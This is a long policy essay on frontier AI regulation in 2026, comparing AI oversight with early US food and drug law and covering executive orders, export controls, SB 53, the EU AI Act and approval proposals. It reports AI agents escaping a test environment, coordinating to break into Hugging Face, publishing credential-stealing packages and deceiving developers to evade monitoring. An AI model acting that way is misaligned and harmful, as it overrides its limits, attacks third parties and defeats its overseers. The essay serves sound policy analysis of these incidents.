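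The signed order of 2 June, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set the maximum at 30 days. It works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may volunteer to give the government access to such a model.
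3. The government may examine the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose partners who will receive early access.

The 30 days therefore end when selected partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

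This pre-market testing was voluntary and covered only cyber risks. The White House science office wrote on X that it was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would harm free speech and innovation. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, replied that Congress should make the testing compulsory and extend it to other dangers, News Times (2026) reported.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order, despite rejecting an "FDA for AI", created a government measure of when a model becomes dangerous, which a compulsory system would need. The closest parallel in the history of food colours is 1907, when the Department of Agriculture listed seven acceptable dyes and offered to certify batches without making either compulsory. But the NSA's tests are secret, whereas the 1907 list was public and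 Hesse later published his reasons for choosing the dyes.

### Export controls as a substitute for law

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. They became available again on 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

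US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if nothing leaves the country. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review doubts that this theory covers answers a model might give in future, because the export bureau has said that potential access alone does not count. The government could in principle have controlled the model itself, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the control list.

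OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) quoted the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

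Critics with different politics concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this point in June. It was written by a supporter of testing who had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, agreed in August. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer called the result the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact, and suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic over an earlier dispute about military uses of Claude.

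One forced withdrawal and one delayed launch are little evidence of a system. The government's motive is also uncertain, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the government's action on Mythos may have been legitimate. But any company that had watched Anthropic lose two products would have found it hard to treat the next request as optional.

The arrangement also avoided a legal obstacle. Just Security pointed out that courts would block compulsory licensing unless an existing or new statute authorized it. But when a company agrees to a request, there may be no order for a court to strike down.

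Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so companies and the public could not read it as confectioners could read the 1906 Act. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of separate decisions about individual companies.

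### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of safety promises without dates. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December they agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| By the end of | What each company promised |
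|---|---|
| December 2026 | To set up its own safety-monitoring staff, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| January 2027 | To adopt basic in-house rules for the controls, and to try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping the accord |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That wording nearly describes the July incident, which probably influenced it. The controls also apply to a company's work before release, which the 30-day review in June's order did not directly address.

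The promises are weak in other ways. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company would face no penalty for missing a date. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the results took another year.

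Candy makers made a similar promise in 1884, when the National Confectioners Association pledged to prevent adulteration. The AI companies' promise is easier to check, since in January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But an accord binds only the companies that sign it, just as the association had no power over firms that never joined. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, is not among the six signatories.

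### Who filled the old roles?

The campaign for the 1906 Act brought together government chemists, journalists, women's clubs and manufacturers. Each has a rough counterpart in 2026.

| Role | 1906 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Harvey Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry | CAISI and the NSA |
| People who exposed the hazard | Adams and Sinclair | Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside evaluators |
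| Organised citizens | The General Federation of Women's Clubs | Civic groups that wrote to the Senate |
| Firms that wanted a rule | Manufacturers that sold across state lines | Anthropic and others that wanted predictable rules |
| President | Roosevelt asked Congress for a law | Trump obtained voluntary promises |

Wiley has the weakest counterpart in AI. His bureau could buy a jar of jam and publish its analysis, and he used those findings in speeches across the country. CAISI and the NSA need a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, and they cannot use classified results to alarm the public. Much of the publicity about AI's hazards has instead come from companies' own reports, which are more detailed than anything a Victorian confectioner disclosed but cover only what the company chose to include.

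The civic groups are a closer match for the women's clubs. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies. They also included Public Citizen, which had petitioned the FDA in 1984 to ban ten dyes. The groups asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts", and complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models.

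The coalition also claimed that the most advanced systems clearly present "plausibly existential" risks, which the Hugging Face incident does not establish. The incident showed that models could escape a test environment and compromise a real company. That is a good reason for stricter controls, but ending humanity would take many further steps.

Some AI firms want regulation, as some food manufacturers did. Transformer reported Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though not in the way it had blocked Anthropic's. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found people in the industry longing for the kind of regulation President Biden favoured, after a bet on Trump's hands-off approach went wrong. Even companies that would prefer no law may want a written one when officials are unpredictable.

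### Has a statute followed?

Congress had not turned any of its frontier AI proposals into law by early December. Five of them show how the debate developed.

| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | June (draft) | Transparency, incident reports and outside verification, with limits on state law for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Annual outside audits, with emergency power to suspend a model |
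| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Power to order a shutdown in certain emergencies |
| SAFE AI Act | 19 November (outline) | A regulator that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones |
| MONITOR Act | Early December | Government approval before release |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. They followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which had three sponsors from each party and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Its sponsors had already proposed outside verification and incident reports in June, although the bill's timing makes it look like a response to Hugging Face. Similarly, the first bill of 1933 contained rules on food colours long before the Elixir deaths led Congress to pass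 its successor.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, also appeared on 23 July (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, said the law was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm".

The FRONTIER Act would impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), compared with $200 for a first shipping offence under the 1906 Act. It would also require Congress's auditors to report each year on whether the private inspectors were still independent of the AI industry. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The Elixir would have met that definition. Nothing published about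 the Hugging Face incident suggests that the actual harm came close, although the bill would let officials act on an imminent risk before the harm occurred.

In the autumn, legislators began to propose stricter controls. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act soon afterwards. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged these two the strongest federal AI bills so far. They reported that both bills and a revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and that none would override stronger state laws.

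The bills could lose some business support by leaving state laws in place. Some manufacturers backed the 1906 Act because they wanted a single national standard. An AI company would gain less from a federal law that added to the strictest state rules instead of replacing them. But the change may win over campaigners. AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft, but in a statement carried by Capitol Releases it welcomed the FRONTIER Act's narrower limits on state law and its strong audit provisions.

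Having several bills is weak evidence that any will pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. General food bills stalled too, for 27 years, although a few passed one house before dying in the other. But only 240 days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the timetable of 3 December, so it is too early to say that the sequence has failed. The food campaign also shows that a bill can wait for years and then pass within months once leaders find it embarrassing to block.

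### Must law wait for a disaster?

AEI, a free-market think tank, published a case for waiting. It accepts that powerful AI poses real risks but prefers standards that practitioners develop and refine "by experience rather than conjecture". It argues that early licensing could lock in bad rules and protect large companies from new competitors. The James Madison Institute adds that a government with control over AI releases can demand political concessions from developers.

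The history of food colours partly supports AEI. Nobody writing a law in 1906 knew enough to set sound limits for every dye, and even Hesse's careful selection included Orange No. 1. Regulators improved their tests in response to failures, but those failures included sick children, and regulators can learn little from a harm unless somebody connects it with the product. Philadelphia bakers sold buns coloured with lead for years before David Denison Stewart worked out why their customers were ill. Similarly, Anthropic learned of its own models' break-ins only when it searched old records.

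The case for acting early depends on how large the first disaster might be. After the Elixir deaths, inspectors recovered what was left of the medicine, and Congress could study what went wrong and prevent it from happening again. If a first AI disaster did permanent damage to a whole society, nobody would get a useful second chance.

Experience is also a poor guide to rare events. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety rule costs $2 billion a year and that the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points a year (2/1,000). If the chance without the rule were exactly 0.2% a year, a disaster would happen on average once in 500 years. A decade without a disaster would then be about 98% likely even without the rule (0.998¹⁰), so it would be almost no evidence about whether the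 rule was needed.

People can abuse the same calculation, because a large enough imagined disaster can justify any rule. Advocates therefore need evidence that the danger is real and that their rule would reduce it. Near misses can provide some of this evidence without a catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident showed that a test environment could fail, which supports rules on containment much better than a limit on model size.

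People can learn from near misses only if they hear about them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports had proved insufficient, and wanted compulsory reporting and powers to investigate "in place before the next major incident". These measures are easier to justify in advance than a power to stop releases, because if the danger turns out to be small, companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a needless ban could have kept a useful product from millions of people.

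Waiting for a disaster before legislating also does not guarantee that the government will leave companies alone in the meantime, because officials who see a danger will use whatever powers they have. In 1937 the FDA seized the Elixir because of its misleading name. In June 2026 the Commerce Department turned to export rules that were poorly suited to an AI model. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress instead give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

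## What could mandatory disclosure achieve for AI?

American state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure. What disclosure can achieve depends on who receives the information. A law can make a company inform its users, the public (including outside experts) or a regulator, and food law after 1906 had a similar duty for each.

| Who learns | Counterpart in food law | Example from AI | What it can change |
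|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A medicine label stating the amount of morphine | A notice of a model's intended uses and restrictions | What people choose and how they use it |
| The public and experts | A published court judgment | A system card | The company's reputation, and what outsiders can check |
| A regulator | A sample tested by the Bureau of Chemistry | A confidential incident report | Investigations, warnings to other companies and later rules |

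Government chemists could test a sweet for any poison they chose, but a regulator who receives an AI company's report learns only what the company looked for and wrote down.

### Who can act on a label?

A parent who saw "morphine" on a bottle of soothing syrup could put it back and buy a different one. Disclosure helped only if the parent read the label, knew what morphine was and had an alternative.

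A notice about an AI model can help some users in the same way. Suppose it states that the model used something outside its sandbox in 3.1% of tests designed to tempt it to do so. A company's head of security might respond by keeping passwords out of the model's reach, but a student who wants help with an essay could do nothing useful with the number.

A notice to users cannot help people who never use the model, such as the developer Claude Mythos 5 targeted during the British government test. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI model, so it had no customers to warn.

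Labels can also protect people who never read them, because a manufacturer may remove an ingredient rather than admit it is there. An AI company might likewise fix a fault before it has to publish the test result. But it might also skip the test, so a duty to publish results is much weaker if nobody requires the tests.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must inform all three audiences:

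- **Users:** With each new model, the company publishes a way to contact it, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions.
- **The public and experts:** The company publishes a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. With each new model, it also summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
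- **The regulator:** The company reports "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It also sends confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators reduced it from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity may worry them more, as Greeley thought a published judgment would worry food manufacturers.

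The Act sets no minimum standard of safety. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said in Nolan and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking those self-chosen rules. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached OpenAI's threshold for high cybersecurity risk, and in February the group said that the company had released it apparently without the safeguards its framework required at that level (Fortune (2026)). By September the group alleged at least three violations. Nolan and Forlini explain that in May OpenAI published a framework under which it would give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI had assessed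 both models under a separate policy, which the Midas Project says has no category for loss of control. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the Act.

These are allegations by one campaign group, and no court has ruled on them. But they show how disclosure to experts can work, because the Midas Project, a small nonprofit, compared OpenAI's promise with its system cards and found a gap without access to the models. However, companies also have a reason to make vaguer promises under this kind of scrutiny, since the Midas Project would have had less to complain about if OpenAI had promised less.

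### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Act counts four things as critical safety incidents:

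1. Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

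Since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, only the rule on deception could apply. In a commentary, LawAI says the hack may have met parts of that rule but doubts that it qualified overall. The rule also depends on the developer's own judgement of whether catastrophic risk has increased, and a developer has an incentive to decide that it has not.

Legislators narrowed SB 53's definition of a reportable incident late in the process. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the changes included limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". In the bleached-flour case of 1914, the US Supreme Court let the government condemn food that might injure somebody. SB 53 requires only a report, and mostly only after somebody has been injured.

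The gap led to calls for a stricter law. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, says Newsom should have signed SB 1047 (Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

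The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing and widen incident reporting. On 1 December Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that an executive order would help agencies prepare for them. None of the bills had passed by then. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting", according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026).

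### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act already applies to general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed.

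| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report on each model | Safety protocols | A summary of the training data |
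| What the regulator receives | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Incident reports | Technical documents on request and incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

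The EU's penalties are much heavier. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override the state laws. The 2025 budget bill originally included a ten-year moratorium on them, which the Senate removed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The *Great American AI Act*, drafted in June 2026, would also have limited state laws, but the autumn's federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it allows the state to accept reports made under federal rules that are at least as strict.

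### Where the European duty may not apply

The EU rule looks stronger than California's because OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Commission's AI Office. However, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU rule has gaps too.

One gap comes from the definition of a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote it for AI products with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules on general-purpose models. Only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face case, and breaking into a database does not count if "property" means physical objects.

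The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code of Practice treats them in much the same way, but neither document binds a court.

The Act also has a gap for unreleased models, because it clearly applies only to models on the EU market. The internal model that did most to cause the Hugging Face incident was never meant for release. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement gave OpenAI a clearer duty to report. If OpenAI had run only the internal model, the duty might not have applied.

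In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the silence, although only OpenAI knows its reasons. The AI Office would have heard about the attack on Hugging Face anyway, because Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

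LawAI recommends that California require developers to report certain observable events, such as a model evading its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, even if no one is hurt. This would remove much of the developer's discretion over what to report. LawAI also wants the duty to cover all of a frontier developer's models, because smaller ones may soon be more capable than today's largest. Reports currently need little more than a date, a reason and a "short and plain statement", so LawAI would also let the state compel records, examine the systems involved and warn other developers whose systems have the same weakness.

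### Adverse-event reporting

Medicine has a much older system for reporting harm. Since 1962 drug companies in the United States have had to tell the FDA about adverse reactions, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a similar system for AI, on the grounds that many risks appear only after release. It would work roughly as follows:

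1. Officials define a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches.
2. They specify what a report must contain and how to file it.
3. Developers must report these events. Users and businesses that build on the models may report them too, along with less serious problems.
4. Developers have a fixed deadline. US road-safety officials, for example, have required crash data from makers of automated driving systems within one day.
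5. The government sends each report to the agency that knows the field, so a failure in a medical device goes to the FDA. Researchers receive anonymised data.
6. The law protects companies that report promptly and honestly, unless they were wilfully negligent.
7. Officials review the list regularly and extend it as they learn.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends a dangerous dose. One hospital might treat this as an isolated mistake, but if five hospitals report it, the FDA can look for a common cause and warn other hospitals. The RADAR project, a partnership between academics and regulators, found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed.

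The protection in step 6 matters because a company that expects a fine for reporting has a reason not to report. Pilots who report mistakes to a NASA-run system receive some immunity from penalties, and Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with greatly improving safety culture in aviation.

The number of reports can mislead if nobody knows how much people use a model. Suppose one model causes 20 reported incidents in a billion tasks and another causes 10 in a million. The first has twice as many reports, but the second has 500 times as many per task. Developers would therefore need to disclose usage figures as well.

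Reports also depend on somebody noticing the harm, so LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

The two proposals differ on how much to collect. Gailmard and colleagues want to start narrowly so that trivial reports do not overwhelm officials, while LawAI wants near misses included from the start. LawAI has the better case for frontier developers, because few companies train frontier models and even Anthropic's search of its old transcripts found only a few serious break-ins. The public is much more likely to send too many reports, so it makes sense to start narrowly there.

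### What companies leave out

A system card is the closest thing AI has to a published laboratory analysis, but the company that made the model usually writes it. The company chooses most of the tests and decides which results to emphasise. SB 53 lets a system card serve as the required report on a new model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company can obey this rule while running few tests. LawAI points out that the confidential summaries have the same weakness, because a developer that examines its internal risks less thoroughly has less to report.

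Outside evaluators can correct a company's account if they have access. In November 2026 METR, which had seen internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't use that evidence to check METR's conclusion.

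Anthropic's reason for the redaction was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. This is a commercial concern, since rivals could copy whatever makes its research faster, and also a safety concern if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous. Readers who see only the redaction cannot tell which mattered more. The security reason is clearer in other cases. A full account of how a model broke into a network could teach criminals to do the same, and details of a biology test could help somebody make a weapon.

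SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act does not say who may ask to see that text.

Food regulators could easily get round trade secrets, because a chemist could find lead in a sweet without knowing the recipe. AI regulators cannot rely as much on testing the finished product, because some of the evidence about risk exists only in a company's internal records. METR's access suggests a partial solution, in which a trusted examiner sees everything and publishes the findings. The public then has to trust the examiner, which is easier if the company cannot choose or dismiss it.

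### Does disclosure build knowledge for later laws?

Supporters of SB 53 can accept many of these limits and still defend it as a first step. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, called this approach "trust but verify". The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, also prefers it to approval before release, because it bases rules on "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms" (Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*).

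The history of food colours partly supports this argument. Hesse could choose seven dyes in 1907 only because others had already tested many of the dyes on sale.

The first year of SB 53 gives mixed evidence. The published frameworks have been useful, since one gave the Midas Project a specific promise to check. The incident reports contributed nothing to the state's response to the Hugging Face incident, which depended on what the victim, OpenAI and outside investigators chose to publish. California proposed stricter rules about four months after the incident became public, so disclosure can inform legislation quickly, but this disclosure was voluntary.

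Disclosures are also hard to combine if every company measures something different. Chemists could compare lead in candy from two cities because they measured the same metal. SB 53 lets each developer define its own risk thresholds, so "high" risk may mean different things at different companies. The baseline standards that California proposed in November could make comparison easier if they include common tests and definitions.

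The state's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Act allows the report to contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents that meet the current definition. Under the state's reading of that definition, the report will not cover the Hugging Face hack.

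## What would approval before release require, and what is said against it?

A company that makes disclosures under California's SB 53 still decides for itself whether to release a model. Approval regulation gives that decision to a regulator. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes this as two linked powers, one to make a firm test its product and the other to decide from the results whether the firm may sell it.

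Each power strengthens the other. A company that needs permission will run its tests the way the regulator wants, and it will run more of them, because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would. A company that will need permission for later products has a further reason to be honest about the current one. The AI Now Institute, a research group, drew a similar lesson from the FDA in 2024. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, quotes the institute's view that controlling entry to the market gives the FDA "a big stick".

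Many of the proposals date from 2023 and 2024, when the danger was still mostly a forecast. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI supported licensing and risk assessments before deployment, and the scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an agency like the FDA. *Certified Safe* proposed requiring approval for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no model had then reached.

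By 2026 California was applying a law with the same threshold, models had broken into real companies' systems, and the federal government had kept models off the market without a statute. But the early plans had lost some support. *Certified Safe* relied on President Biden's executive order requiring owners of the largest computing clusters to report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

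### The steps of an approval

*Certified Safe* models its plan on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. An imagined agency, the Federal AI Administration, would have to agree at the end of each phase before the developer could continue.

| Phase | What the developer supplies | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The amount of computing power it intends to use | Whether the model needs certification |
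| Before training | The design, a timetable, predicted capabilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Test results from intermediate versions, and a plan for the final tests | What the model must satisfy before release, and whether to pause training |
| Final testing | Results and arguments for each requirement | Whether to allow release, and on what conditions |
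| After release | New test results, incident reports and notice of changes | Whether to fine the developer, or suspend or revoke approval |

Under this plan, the product is the model, not the applications that other companies build with it. The certificate lists the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. A model that only trusted employees will use could therefore face different requirements from one that anybody can use.

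The evidence has to show that a model meets a list of requirements the agency writes for it. *Certified Safe* says these should be demonstrable, specific and comprehensive, and gives examples from aviation. An aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had so many unusual features that the FAA added 32 special conditions. An engineer can test the lights by timing them, but the suggested AI equivalent, a low rate of harmful answers on a bias benchmark, is a much weaker guide to what happens with real users. *Certified Safe* does not include a full list of requirements for AI. It rates both writing that list and proving that a model meets it as "deep" problems, which need much more work before approval can succeed.

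The developer carries out most of the tests. The agency has full access to the model, watches some experiments, repeats others without telling the developer in advance which ones, and can run secret tests of its own. If a developer falsifies the results of three out of 100 experiments and the agency repeats 20 chosen at random, the chance that it repeats at least one of the falsified experiments is 1 − (80 × 79 × 78)/(100 × 99 × 98), or about 49%. Repeating experiments cannot reveal a danger that none of the 100 was designed to find.

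A board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials makes the final decision. If the developer later retrains an approved model to fix a fault, it must notify the agency and may have to repeat a sample of the tests, but the model usually stays in use meanwhile. Colour law is stricter, because a manufacturer cannot use a new batch of dye until the FDA has passed it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, emphasised these later stages in its 2023 report *Safe Before Sale*. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the institute pointed out that the FDA can inspect a drug company's data and systems at will, reviews new evidence on approved drugs every six to twelve months, and makes companies report failures to a central registry. Under this model, oversight continues after approval and needs staff for as long as the product is in use.

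### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

Carpenter is a leading historian of the FDA. He and Ezell do not think the agency's methods transfer easily to AI, and they identify four main difficulties.

The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. A developer can retrain a model, and a customer can connect it to new tools, after which the old test results may no longer apply. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by defining a "substantial modification", such as publishing a model's weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. Officials would still have to decide which changes qualify, without requiring new assessments for trivial ones or letting a model change so much that its assessment no longer describes it.

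Regulators also know much less about what can go wrong with AI than with drugs. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors can measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. For AI, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the known dangers, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake of choosing the strictest rule whenever somebody can imagine a terrible outcome.

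The third difficulty is that the danger can spread. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but somebody can steal a rejected model and run it elsewhere. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules. The history of drug regulation gives some reason for optimism, because European regulators moved towards the stricter American standards. But a drug company had to satisfy the FDA to sell to Americans, wherever it did its research, whereas a foreign AI model can harm Americans without being sold in the United States.

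Finally, many organisations share responsibility. The company that offers a model to the public may not be the one that trained it, and may know too little about the model to test it properly. Drug approval depends on doctors and pharmacists to control what happens after a sale, and AI has no comparable profession.

Even a well-established regulator struggles to make companies finish their tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Staffing is another obstacle. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners and have no comparable workforce for AI.

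Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. The 1906 Act only let the government take action against drugs already on the market, and approval developed over decades as scientists improved their tests. They suggest that lighter rules on AI could lead to similar learning, but concede that there might not be time for it with the worst risks.

### What the 2026 proposals would do

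Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks disclosure alone is no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic favoured transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed rule could easily have missed them. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to regulate frontier models as the FAA regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

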